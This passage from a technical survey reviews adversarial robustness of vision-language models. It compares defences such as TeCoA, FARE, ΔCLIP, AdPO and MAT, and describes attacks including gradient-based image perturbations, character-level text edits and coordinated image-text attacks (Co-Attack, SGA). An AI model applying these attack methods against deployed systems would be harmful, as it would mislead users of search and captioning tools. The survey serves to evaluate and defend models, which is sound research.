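Waseda and colleagues found that the attack lowered each encoder's accuracy by at least 21 points. Schlarmann and colleagues also measured drops of more than 20 points for both TeCoA and FARE. Nie and colleagues measured much smaller drops of 1.4 points for TeCoA and 3.4 for FARE.

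The blur's effect is also suspicious. On Caltech256, the filter alone raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 0% to 57.5%. Blurring is a smooth operation, so an attacker who knows about the filter can compute gradients through it. The filter shouldn't protect CLIP this well against such an attacker.

One possible explanation is that the attack used gradients from the original CLIP instead of the altered model. Schlarmann and colleagues showed that adversarial images made on the original CLIP barely affect TeCoA and FARE. Such images might also fail against a CLIP with a blur or a single new layer, which would make robustness seem to come from wherever the first change was made. Nie and colleagues don't describe an adaptive attack on R-Adapt, so its robust accuracy is unproven. The comparisons made without attacks are better evidence, but they show only that fine-tuning changes the early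 layers a lot, not that those changes are the main source of robustness.

### Do the rankings survive a change of settings?

PMG-AFT's advantage over TeCoA depends on who trained the models and how. All three studies below tested the models with AutoAttack or its gradient attacks, at the radius shown.

| Study | Training images | Radius | TeCoA, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | TeCoA, robust | PMG-AFT, robust |
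|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.0% | 55.7% | 10.3% | 17.9% |
| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | 1/255 | 51.4% | 54.3% | 32.2% | 33.9% |
| Waseda and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 43.3% | 43.1% | 21.8% | 23.6% |

On TinyImageNet, PMG-AFT led by more than seven points on both measures. On ImageNet, its lead in robustness shrank to less than two points in both studies. TinyImageNet has only 100,000 images in 200 classes, at 64 × 64 pixels, so overfitting is a greater risk and guidance from the original model has more to correct.

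In the last row, PMG-AFT has no advantage on clean images. Waseda and colleagues trained TeCoA with the improved settings of Schlarmann and colleagues: ten attack steps instead of two, two epochs instead of ten, and the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. They confirmed that these settings improve TeCoA. For PMG-AFT, they kept its developers' settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage, so a fair comparison would tune both methods.

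FARE is even more sensitive. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 with each method at 1/255, using ten-step attacks, FARE was almost as robust as TeCoA at that radius. In the study by Xing and colleagues, FARE was 11 points behind TeCoA. They trained with two-step attacks, which may be too few steps for FARE because its attack has little gradient to follow at first. AdvFLYP's large lead over FARE might therefore shrink if both were trained with ten-step attacks. Xing and colleagues also didn't compare AdvFLYP with QT-AFT, the most similar competing method in design.

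TGA-ZSR's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. Its developers trained it only on TinyImageNet, but Xing and colleagues retrained it on ImageNet. The retrained model had 37.93% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255, higher than TeCoA, PMG-AFT or FARE. Under AutoAttack it had 0.07%, the lowest of the fine-tuned encoders. The original CLIP had 0.05%, so the training had added almost no real robustness. Such a large gap between two attacks at the same radius is a typical sign of gradient masking.

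Waseda and colleagues found a similar collapse at 4/255. Their retrained TGA-ZSR had 15.8% accuracy under PGD and 0.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. However, its accuracy in their AutoAttack table is 10.3%. Its clean accuracy is also 51.1% in that table but over 56% in the others, so the results may come from different versions of the model. Nie and colleagues report 50.2% accuracy for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at the same radius, with the same unusually small drop as for the other methods.

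Waseda and colleagues attribute TGA-ZSR's poor results to the change of dataset, since its settings were chosen for TinyImageNet. The version trained on TinyImageNet may be more robust than these retrained versions, but its ranking under PGD on ImageNet doesn't measure how well it resists a stronger attack.

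## What is gained by adversarial training during pre-training and instruction tuning?

Fine-tuning has to make an ordinary CLIP robust without destroying its existing abilities. Developers can instead use adversarial examples during pre-training, when the image encoder is first trained to match pictures with text. They can also use adversarial examples during instruction tuning, when a language model is trained to answer questions about pictures. Adversarial pre-training takes hundreds of times as much computation as FARE's two passes over ImageNet, but it has produced the largest gains in robustness so far.

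### VILLA: adversarial training for accuracy

In *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) carried out the first large-scale adversarial training of a vision-language model. They wanted to improve its answers on ordinary inputs, not defend it against attackers. Models at the time learned from large collections of captioned images, but they easily overfitted during fine-tuning because each task had few labelled examples. The 2014 experiments on handwritten digits had suggested that adversarial training can reduce overfitting.

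Their method, VILLA, perturbs embeddings instead of pixels. They applied it mainly to UNITER, a model that receives a picture as a set of vectors from a fixed object detector, one for each region, together with an embedding for each word. Write v for the region vectors, w for the word embeddings and y for the right answer. VILLA's loss is

$$L(v,w,y)+\max_{\lVert\delta_v\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(v+\delta_v,w,y)+\max_{\lVert\delta_w\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(v,w+\delta_w,y)+\alpha R_{\text{KL}}.$$

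The first term is the ordinary loss, and the next two are the losses when the picture and the text are attacked separately. The last keeps the model's answer probabilities on perturbed inputs close to those on clean ones, much as TRADES does. Perturbing embeddings allows small changes to text, since a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a tiny amount. A perturbed embedding needn't correspond to any real word, because Gan and colleagues cared only about its effect on training.

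VILLA also reduces the computation needed for the attack. Ordinary PGD training updates the weights using only the final example from each attack. VILLA instead computes a gradient for the weights at every attack step, which takes almost no extra computation, and averages these gradients to make one update.

VILLA, which applies adversarial training in both pre-training and fine-tuning, raised the larger UNITER model's score from 74.02 to 74.87 on visual question answering and from 62.8 to 65.7 on a test of visual commonsense reasoning. Both gains were measured on clean inputs. An attacker changes pixels, and those changes pass through the object detector, which VILLA doesn't modify. The gains therefore show that adversarial training can improve accuracy, but they aren't evidence that it protects against attacks.

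### Adversarial pre-training on web data

AdvXL, which set an ImageNet robustness record in 2024, applied adversarial training to pixels on a much larger scale. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL's two training stages. The first trains an image encoder on attacked pictures from web collections of around a billion images, with CLIP's frozen text encoder supplying the targets. The second adversarially fine-tunes the encoder on ImageNet. The first stage resembles TeCoA, except that the encoder learns from varied web text instead of a fixed list of class names and is trained to be robust from the start.

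Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, went further and built a robust CLIP, called ΔCLIP, and several versions of LLaVA that use it. The team included two of AdvXL's developers and Bartoldson, who had led the scaling study on CIFAR-10. They trained ΔCLIP with CLIP's own contrastive loss. If φ is the image encoder and a batch contains N images xᵢ with captions tᵢ, training solves

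$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{con}}\big(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_N+\delta_N;\;t_1,\dots,t_N\big)\Big].$$

The attack alters the images so that they match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to restore the right matches. AdvFLYP later used this approach to fine-tune an existing CLIP model on a million image-caption pairs.

Wang and colleagues first trained the text encoder on clean data, then froze it. The image-caption pairs came from DataComp-1B, a public web collection, and half the captions were synthetic and described the pictures in more detail. They also added a loss that trains the model to write the caption, because early experiments suggested that it improved both clean and robust performance.

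They kept the cost down by starting with small pictures and weak attacks.

| Stage | Picture size | Training samples | Attack steps | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

By a rough calculation, using full-size pictures and four attack steps throughout would take nearly nine times as much computation as this schedule. ΔCLIP's encoder cuts each picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, giving 64 patches in stage 1, 256 in stage 2 and 576 in stage 3. The calculation assumes that each attack step and each weight update takes one gradient computation, and that the work this involves is proportional to the number of patches. The three stages then take about 1.9 trillion patch computations.

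The total is still about 260 times that of FARE's fine-tuning, even before counting ΔCLIP's larger encoder or the separate training of its text encoder. The main run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's machine-learning processors. Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary CLIP training. Bartoldson and colleagues give a similar figure, ninefold, for a ten-step attack on CIFAR-10. The shorter attacks used to train ΔCLIP make each update take less computation than that. Few groups can afford such a run, but most laboratories could repeat FARE's.

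### How robust is ΔCLIP?

Wang and colleagues tested the encoders with two 100-step gradient attacks from AutoAttack on 1,000 images per dataset. The TeCoA and FARE encoders in the table were fine-tuned at 4/255.

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | FARE, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 | ΔCLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
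| ObjectNet (household objects) | 68.9% | 43.9% | 63.3% | 13.1% | 9.7% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 76.3% | 95.1% | 29.7% | 27.2% | 68.0% |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2% | 87.1% | 92.1% | 55.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 58.0% | 77.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% | 66.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9% | 63.8% | 91.7% | 8.5% | 12.7% | 88.0% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31.6% | 22.0% | 40.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 30.4% |
| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 18.2% | 37.8% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

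Although TeCoA and FARE were trained for robustness on ImageNet, ΔCLIP still beats them there by at least 17 points, and by much more on most other datasets. Across the nine datasets that aren't variants of ImageNet, robust accuracy averages 56% for ΔCLIP and 24% for FARE. Clean accuracy averages 73% for ΔCLIP, 57% for FARE, and 73% for the original CLIP. Wang and colleagues suspect that brief training on ImageNet causes severe overfitting, which is consistent with the fine-tuning experiments that used captions or web images.

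The most striking result is on Stanford Cars, where the attack lowers ΔCLIP's accuracy by less than four points, although telling one car model from another depends on small details. The same attack lowers its accuracy by 27 points on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes look very different from one another. The attack reduces FARE's accuracy to 12.7%, matching the figure in the FARE paper, so the test seems to work. An independent attack designed for ΔCLIP would still be useful.

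Satellite images remain an exception. ΔCLIP correctly classifies more clean EuroSAT images than FARE does, but far fewer than the original CLIP. Under attack, it classifies only 5.0% correctly, half the rate of random guessing. Training on more than five billion samples evidently didn't give it robust features for satellite images, which are rare on the web.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial pre-training. ΔCLIP has a larger encoder than the other models in the table (a ViT-H/14 instead of a ViT-L/14), takes larger input images and was trained on different images and captions. The training data matter on Stanford Cars, where OpenCLIP, an ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, has a clean accuracy of 89.6%, almost 12 points above OpenAI's CLIP. ΔCLIP's data may therefore explain much of its high clean accuracy on that dataset.

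Wang and colleagues also claim that their models are robust with little or no loss of clean performance. To test this for ΔCLIP, they would have to compare it with an ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on the same data. That model would probably be more accurate on clean images than the smaller CLIP in the table, in which case adversarial training causes a loss of clean accuracy that the table doesn't show.

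### Adversarial instruction tuning

To build a version of LLaVA on ΔCLIP, Wang and colleagues repeated LLaVA's normal training with the new encoder. They called the result ΔLLaVA. They then made a second version, Δ²LLaVA, with attacked pictures during instruction tuning. If L_text is the loss that an untargeted attack on the text raises, this training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L_{\text{text}}(\theta,\delta).$$

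The attack makes each correct token less likely, and the model learns to produce it anyway. LLaVA's normal recipe freezes the encoder, but here θ includes the encoder's weights, which were trained at one-twentieth the learning rate of the others. The researchers trained one model with three-step attacks at 4/255 and another with five-step attacks at 8/255. The second took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs, so many more groups could run this stage than the pre-training.

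The table gives CIDEr caption scores on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2. Like FARE's developers, Wang and colleagues tested with a sequence of attacks, running the slowest only on images where the faster ones had failed.

| LLaVA's encoder and tuning | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
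| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the improvement over FARE comes from the encoder. Ordinary tuning with ΔCLIP doubles FARE's VQAv2 accuracy at both radii, and adversarial tuning adds less. Its largest gain is on VQAv2 at 8/255, where accuracy rises from 41.1% to 52.4%. However, that model loses more than five points of clean accuracy, and its captions at 4/255 are worse than with ordinary tuning. Training at 4/255 is the better compromise for most purposes, because it improves every robust score in the table and lowers clean VQAv2 accuracy by one point.

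In the table, ΔLLaVA scores higher than the original LLaVA on clean questions because its CLIP takes larger images, 336 × 336 pixels instead of 224 × 224. Wang and colleagues also compared it on clean questions with a LLaVA whose CLIP takes 336 × 336 pixels. ΔLLaVA scored slightly lower, with 75.9% against 76.6% on VQAv2 and 45.1% against 46.1% on TextVQA, which requires reading. FARE's LLaVA scored only 67.8% and 27.1% on the same tests.

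Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks at 4/255, using six target texts on ten images each, and none of the models with a robust encoder ever produced the target. But their average caption scores under attack differed greatly, at 65.2 with TeCoA, 80.4 with FARE, and 121.1 with ΔCLIP and ordinary tuning.

### Why it fails with an ordinary encoder

Adversarial instruction tuning takes much less compute than adversarial pre-training, but it worked poorly alone in two studies. When Wang and colleagues tried it on a LLaVA with the original CLIP, the model collapsed completely. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found a similar result in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. On clean images, the average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, both fell to zero.

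They suggest that training on fragile visual features disrupts the link between images and text. This probably happens because the attack changes the original CLIP's output so much that it no longer describes the picture. The language model must then produce the right answer from misleading input, and the easiest way to do that is to rely less on the picture. By default, Malik and colleagues left the encoder frozen during this training, and the language model can't recover information that the encoder has lost. But Wang and colleagues let the encoder change slowly and the model still collapsed, so a frozen encoder isn't the whole explanation.

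Malik and colleagues got the best results with a robust encoder when they kept it frozen. Training it during adversarial instruction tuning lowered the caption score under the strongest attack from 43.5 to 35.1, but slightly improved clean performance. This is a reason to doubt Wang and colleagues' decision to train the encoder in Δ²LLaVA, although they used a very low learning rate for it and don't report results with a frozen encoder. Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial examples in LLaVA's first stage, which trains only the projection. That changed the scores by less than two points, so it wasn't worth the extra computation.

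### Predicting which encoders will work

Training a chat model just to find out whether an encoder suits it is expensive. *Robust-LLaVA* proposed a cheaper test. Take a robust encoder φ_r, keep it frozen and train a single matrix W that maps its output to the output of CLIP's encoder φ_c:

$$\min_W\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert\phi_c(x_i)-W\phi_r(x_i)\rVert_2^2,$$

where B is the number of images in a batch from ImageNet. The combined encoder Wφ_r can then classify pictures by comparing them with CLIP's text embeddings. The last step is to measure its robust accuracy on other datasets, using ten-step PGD at 1/255. An encoder does well only if its features are robust and also contain what CLIP's text embeddings describe. LLaVA's projection does a similar job, so an encoder that a single matrix can link to text should also be easy to link to a language model.

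Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet, such as a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101, stayed below 60% robust accuracy on every dataset. The two largest AdvXL encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, kept their robustness and gained CLIP's ability to recognise new classes. Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA with these two. Under an attack at 4/255, LLaVA with AdvXL-G scored 76.6 on COCO captioning, compared with 35.1 for FARE.

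AdvXL-G did worse than FARE on clean pictures, with a COCO caption score of 110.4 against 117.3 and TextVQA accuracy of 24.3% against 33.4%. This may be because AdvXL's second stage trains the encoder to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes, which does not require preserving details such as writing.

The 2026 study supports that explanation. Malik and colleagues also tried two encoders from AdvXL's first stage, without the fine-tuning on ImageNet. The smaller one, AdvXLCLIP-L, is a ViT-L/14 like the encoder in the original LLaVA. FARE was retrained at 336 × 336 pixels to match. The table shows averages over two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four sets of questions (accuracy) under a sequence of strong attacks at 8/255.

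| LLaVA's encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L beat AdvXL-G on every reported measure even though it is not a larger model, so AdvXL-G's extra training on ImageNet seems to have hurt more than it helped. On TextVQA, AdvXLCLIP-L had a clean accuracy of 39.0%, compared with 22.6% for AdvXL-G.

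The table also helps answer the question ΔCLIP left open. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as FARE's encoder, yet its caption score under attack is more than three times as high. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H scored 44.2, less than three points above AdvXLCLIP-L. Encoder size therefore explains little of the advantage over fine-tuning. AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE still differ in training data and length of adversarial training, and these experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

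The language model's training may also contribute to AdvXLCLIP-L's lead over FARE. Malik and colleagues call FARE a plug-in encoder, meaning that it replaces CLIP's encoder in a finished system, but they also say that all the encoders in their main comparison went through LLaVA's standard training. If LLaVA wasn't trained with FARE in place, part of AdvXLCLIP-L's lead comes from its language model having adapted to it.

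The results are stronger than the evidence that the low-compute test predicts success in a chat model. The 2026 study put three of the robust encoders for which it reports test results into LLaVA. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G passed the test and did well in LLaVA, while the ViT-B/16 failed it and did badly, with a caption score of 54.3 on clean images and 7.3 under attack. The published test results don't include the best encoders, which come from AdvXL's first stage. So the test can tell a very good encoder from a poor one, but nobody has shown that it can rank several good ones.

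For the same reason, the study doesn't establish its claim that training on images with text matters more than scale. The ViT-B/16 was adversarially trained without text, but it is also much smaller and was trained on far fewer images. A fairer test would compare it with an encoder trained adversarially on web-scale images without captions.

Robust pre-training also avoids most of the extra hallucination that fine-tuning causes. In the 2026 study, the original LLaVA had an average F1 score of 86.4 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture. FARE scored 77.1, and AdvXLCLIP-L scored 83.4, or 84.8 with adversarial instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 85.9 for the original LLaVA, 77.8 for FARE and 84.8 for ΔCLIP with ordinary tuning.

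### Preference optimisation

Most groups lack the resources for web-scale training, so some have looked for a better training signal for ordinary fine-tuning. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that takes its signal from a language model's answers but changes only the image encoder. The finished encoder can therefore replace the one in LLaVA directly, as FARE's can.

The method adapts direct preference optimisation, a way to train language models on pairs of answers in which one is better. For each picture, an attack like FARE's first produces an altered version. A small vision-language model with a 450-million-parameter language model then describes both. AdPO treats the description of the clean picture, w, as the preferred answer and the description of the attacked picture, l, as the rejected one. If x is the clean picture, z the attacked one, p_θ the model in training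 and p_org a frozen copy of the original, the first part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{PIO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(w\mid x)}{p_{\text{org}}(w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(l\mid z)}{p_{\text{org}}(l\mid z)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the good description by 1 and lowers that of the bad one by 9. The value inside σ becomes 0.1 × 10, or 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

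This loss rewards good descriptions of clean pictures and discourages bad descriptions of attacked ones, but it never asks for a good description of an attacked picture. AdPO therefore adds a second part. If p_t is the probability of the t-th token of w, given the attacked picture and the earlier tokens, the second part is

$$L_{\text{AIO}}=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t.$$

The operator sg means that the algorithm treats p_t as a fixed weight when it computes the gradient. The gradient of log p_t is the gradient of p_t multiplied by 1/p_t, so without this weight, the gradient for a token with a probability of 1% would be multiplied by 100. The weight cancels that factor, so a few unlikely tokens can't dominate training. Liu and colleagues chose the weight to limit overfitting.

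They trained for two epochs on ImageNet at 2/255, like one version of FARE, and put the encoder into LLaVA-1.5.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 47.6 | 73.6% | 37.6% |

If these results hold up, AdPO removes most of the loss in clean performance from fine-tuning and makes the model much more robust. In a test of targeted attacks at 4/255, the attacker's text appeared in none of 100 cases with AdPO and in three with FARE, but that difference is too small to mean much.

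Malik, Naseer and Khan tested AdPO on COCO and VQAv2 under the stronger sequence of attacks. AdPO still did better than FARE on clean and attacked images, but they describe the two as similarly limited under these attacks and well behind AdvXLCLIP-L. AdPO's advantage over FARE therefore held in an independent test, though its size seems to depend on the attack. Unlike FARE, AdPO trains on the text that a model writes, so its encoder may be better prepared for attacks on captions than for other uses.

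### Captions and clean features together

Dual adversarial fine-tuning (DAFT), from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, also trains only the image encoder. It combines FARE's distance from the original embedding with a loss on captions, as QT-AFT had done a year earlier. The main difference is that DAFT compares each attacked picture with just two captions. If t⁺ is the embedding of its own caption and t⁻ that of the most similar wrong caption in the batch, the loss is

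$$\max\big(\cos(\phi(z),t^-)-\cos(\phi(z),t^+)+a,\;0\big)+\gamma\,\lVert\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)-\phi(z)\rVert_2^2,$$

with a = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. The margin a means that the right caption must win by at least 0.2 before the first term disappears. If the attacked picture has a similarity of 0.25 with its own caption and 0.22 with the wrong one, the first term is 0.17, even though the right caption is ahead.

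The researchers trained DAFT, FARE and TeCoA on the same COCO images, which have human-written captions. DAFT slightly improved on FARE in every robust average at 4/255. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 21.6% to 23.0%, the caption score in LLaVA from 30.6 to 32.7 and question-answering accuracy from 23.6% to 24.5%. The corresponding clean averages each fell by between half a point and two points. DAFT's robustness gains are much smaller than the difference between FARE and the web-scale encoders.

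A separate experiment may overstate the advantage of captions over class labels. Robust zero-shot accuracy at 2/255 was 38.9% for DAFT, which uses captions, and 26.5% when labels replaced them. But all three averages reported for the version with labels are identical to those reported for PMG-AFT, so it may not have been a separate run with DAFT's own loss. If so, other differences between PMG-AFT and DAFT could account for some of the gap. In the more controlled comparison by Waseda and colleagues, the gap between captions and labels was only 2.5 points.

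## Does protecting images also protect against altered text?

Almost all the defences described so far protect CLIP only against altered images, but an attacker may also be able to change the text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, tested whether a robust image encoder helps in that case. They had CLIP sort news articles into four topics while an attacker changed one character in each article. CLIP's accuracy was 44.7% with its original image encoder and 44.5% with FARE's, so the robust image encoder did not help.

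Altered text matters most when someone other than the user supplies it. For example, a seller could change a few words in a product description to move the product up the search results.

### How attacks change text

Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so VILLA perturbed word embeddings instead. But an attacker has to submit real text, so attackers try many edits and keep the most damaging ones.

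Character edits are usually limited by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The limit, k, corresponds to ε for images. A text of m characters has 2m + 1 places for an edit, counting the characters and the gaps around them. With an alphabet of 100 characters, a 50-character caption has about 10,000 possible one-character edits and about 100 million combinations of two. Charmer, the attack Abad Rocamora and colleagues used for testing, saves time by finding the most promising places first and trying every character only there.

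A small edit can change a prompt's meaning. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any two-character edit to the prompts for an image generator, the attack turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop sign" into "shop sign". A generator that draws a shop sign when the prompt asks for one has made no mistake. The researchers therefore banned edits that create a new English word, using a dictionary to check. This rule allows "!rizzly bear" but not "grizzly beer". It missed the change from "grass" to "grads" because "grads" wasn't in the dictionary. Other researchers only let a character be replaced by one near it on the keyboard, or don't allow changes to the first and last letters of each word.

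Attacks can also replace whole words. BERT-Attack, a common method, finds the words that most affect the model's output and replaces them with plausible alternatives generated by a language model. The retrieval studies below allow one changed word per caption. Preserving meaning is even harder when whole words are replaced. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which 56.5% of word-level attacks changed the sentence's meaning. Some of a model's apparent errors may therefore be correct responses to the new meaning.

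### Changing image and text together

Most research on joint attacks uses retrieval, where a model finds the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. CLIP ranks the candidates by similarity, so an attacker who controls both inputs can lower a matching pair's similarity by altering both the picture and the caption.

Suppose the embeddings of a picture and its caption have a cosine similarity of 0.27, which is an angle of about 74 degrees. An attack can turn the picture's embedding by 4 degrees and the caption's by 2, all in the same plane. Turning only the picture's embedding away from the caption's lowers the similarity to 0.20. Turning the two embeddings away from each other lowers it to 0.17. But if both turn in the same direction, the similarity falls only to 0.24, because the change to the text undoes part of the damage.

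Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, found such conflicts in practice and designed Co-Attack to avoid them. It changes the text first, because text is harder to optimise, and then adjusts the image to suit. Write x and x′ for the original and altered images, t′ for the altered text, φ for the image encoder and ψ for the text encoder. For CLIP, PGD looks for the image that maximises

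$$D\big(\phi(x'),\phi(x)\big)+3\,D\big(\phi(x'),\psi(t')\big),$$

where D is the KL divergence between two embeddings. The first term moves the picture away from its original embedding, and the second moves it away from the altered caption.

The table shows how often each attack displaced the right match from first place on Flickr30k. The model is a CLIP ViT-B/16, and the attacker could change pixels by 2/255 and replace one word.

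| Attack | Finding the caption | Finding the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 19.6% | 20.9% |
| Image only | 56.2% | 43.7% |
| Both, computed separately | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| Both, coordinated (Co-Attack) | 73.8% | 58.1% |

Coordinating the changes didn't always help. Zhang and colleagues also attacked ALBEF, a model with a third network that combines the outputs of its image and text encoders. When ALBEF had to find captions for COCO pictures, Co-Attack succeeded 58.8% of the time, while changing the image and text separately succeeded 60.5% of the time.

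Co-Attack also transferred poorly to other models. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, traced about half of the failures to pictures having several good captions. An attack that pushes a picture away from one caption may leave it close to another, which the target model then ranks first. Their attack, SGA, pushes the picture away from several altered captions at once, at several image sizes. With images and captions made on ALBEF, SGA succeeded against ALBEF 97.2% of the time, compared with 80.6% for Co-Attack. Against TCL, a model with the same architecture, SGA's success rate was 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack's.

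### Multimodal adversarial training

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) proposed adversarial training against image, text and joint attacks on CLIP. A month later, in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024) presented a defence that trains models on altered images and altered text together. They describe it as the first defence against joint attacks, although the earlier paper also covers them.

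The method, multimodal adversarial training (MAT), puts both changes into the usual min-max objective:

$$\min_{\phi,\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{x',\,t'}\;L_{\text{con}}\big(\phi(x'),\psi(t')\big)\Big],$$

where L_con is CLIP's contrastive loss over a batch. Solving the inner problem directly is impractical, because the attack would have to recompute the loss for the whole batch for each candidate word. Waseda and colleagues found that this made each training step 52 times slower. MAT instead works on one pair at a time:

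1. BERT-Attack replaces one word in the caption to lower its similarity with the picture.
2. Two steps of PGD change the picture by up to 2/255 to lower its similarity with the altered caption.
3. The training algorithm updates both encoders to reduce the contrastive loss on the altered pairs.

An extended version, MAT+, uses several captions per picture. One caption may say only that a man wears glasses, while another also mentions his orange hat, and a model trained on both learns more of the descriptions that fit the picture. Flickr30k and COCO have five human-written captions for each picture. MAT uses only the first, because image-text data from the web usually has one caption per picture. The best version of MAT+ for CLIP uses all five.

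The table shows how often CLIP ViT-B/16 ranked a correct caption first on Flickr30k. Waseda and colleagues adapted TeCoA to retrieval by training on captions instead of class names. The joint attack is SGA.

| Training | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75.4% | 0.6% |
| FARE | 75.9% | 69.7% | 53.2% | 27.1% |
| TeCoA, adapted | 83.1% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 27.5% |
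| MAT | 83.7% | 77.4% | 72.2% | 37.5% |
| MAT+ | 85.7% | 82.0% | 77.6% | 45.6% |

The adapted TeCoA loses 5 points under the image attack, 18 under the text attack, and 56 under SGA. The SGA loss is larger partly because SGA is a stronger attack, but even under the older Co-Attack, TeCoA loses 30 points, more than the two separate losses combined.

MAT's advantage over TeCoA is clearest under the joint attack. If an attacker can change only the text, ordinary fine-tuning does better than MAT, because it is much more accurate on unaltered pairs to begin with and changing a single word does limited damage. MAT+ beats both, though it is more than six points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered pairs.

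COCO is harder because its test set has 5,000 images instead of 1,000. Accuracy under the joint attack was 9.6% for TeCoA, 17.7% for MAT and 21.3% for MAT+. All these tests use PGD and word replacement, as the training does, so a different kind of attack might lower accuracy further.

The extra captions help partly because they are extra data. In a controlled test, Waseda and colleagues started with 30,000 COCO pairs and added two pictures and two captions to each. Treating the additions as separate pairs raised accuracy under the joint attack from 10.8% to 15.5% in one direction of retrieval. Linking each original picture to all its captions, and each original caption to all its pictures, instead raised it to 16.3%, only 0.8 points more. The links helped more on clean inputs, adding over four points.

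### A robust text encoder

Abad Rocamora and colleagues took a different route and trained the text encoder by itself. Their method, LEAF, applies FARE's loss to text. Write t for the original text, t′ for a permitted edit and ψ_Org for the original text encoder. The loss is

$$L_{\text{TextFARE}}(\psi,t)=\max_{d(t,t')\le k}\lVert\psi(t')-\psi_{\text{Org}}(t)\rVert_2^2,$$

where d is the Levenshtein distance. They trained with k = 1 and the rule against new English words, on 80,000 captions from a public web collection. Because both losses keep embeddings near their original positions, the new text encoder can work with FARE's image encoder even though the two were trained separately.

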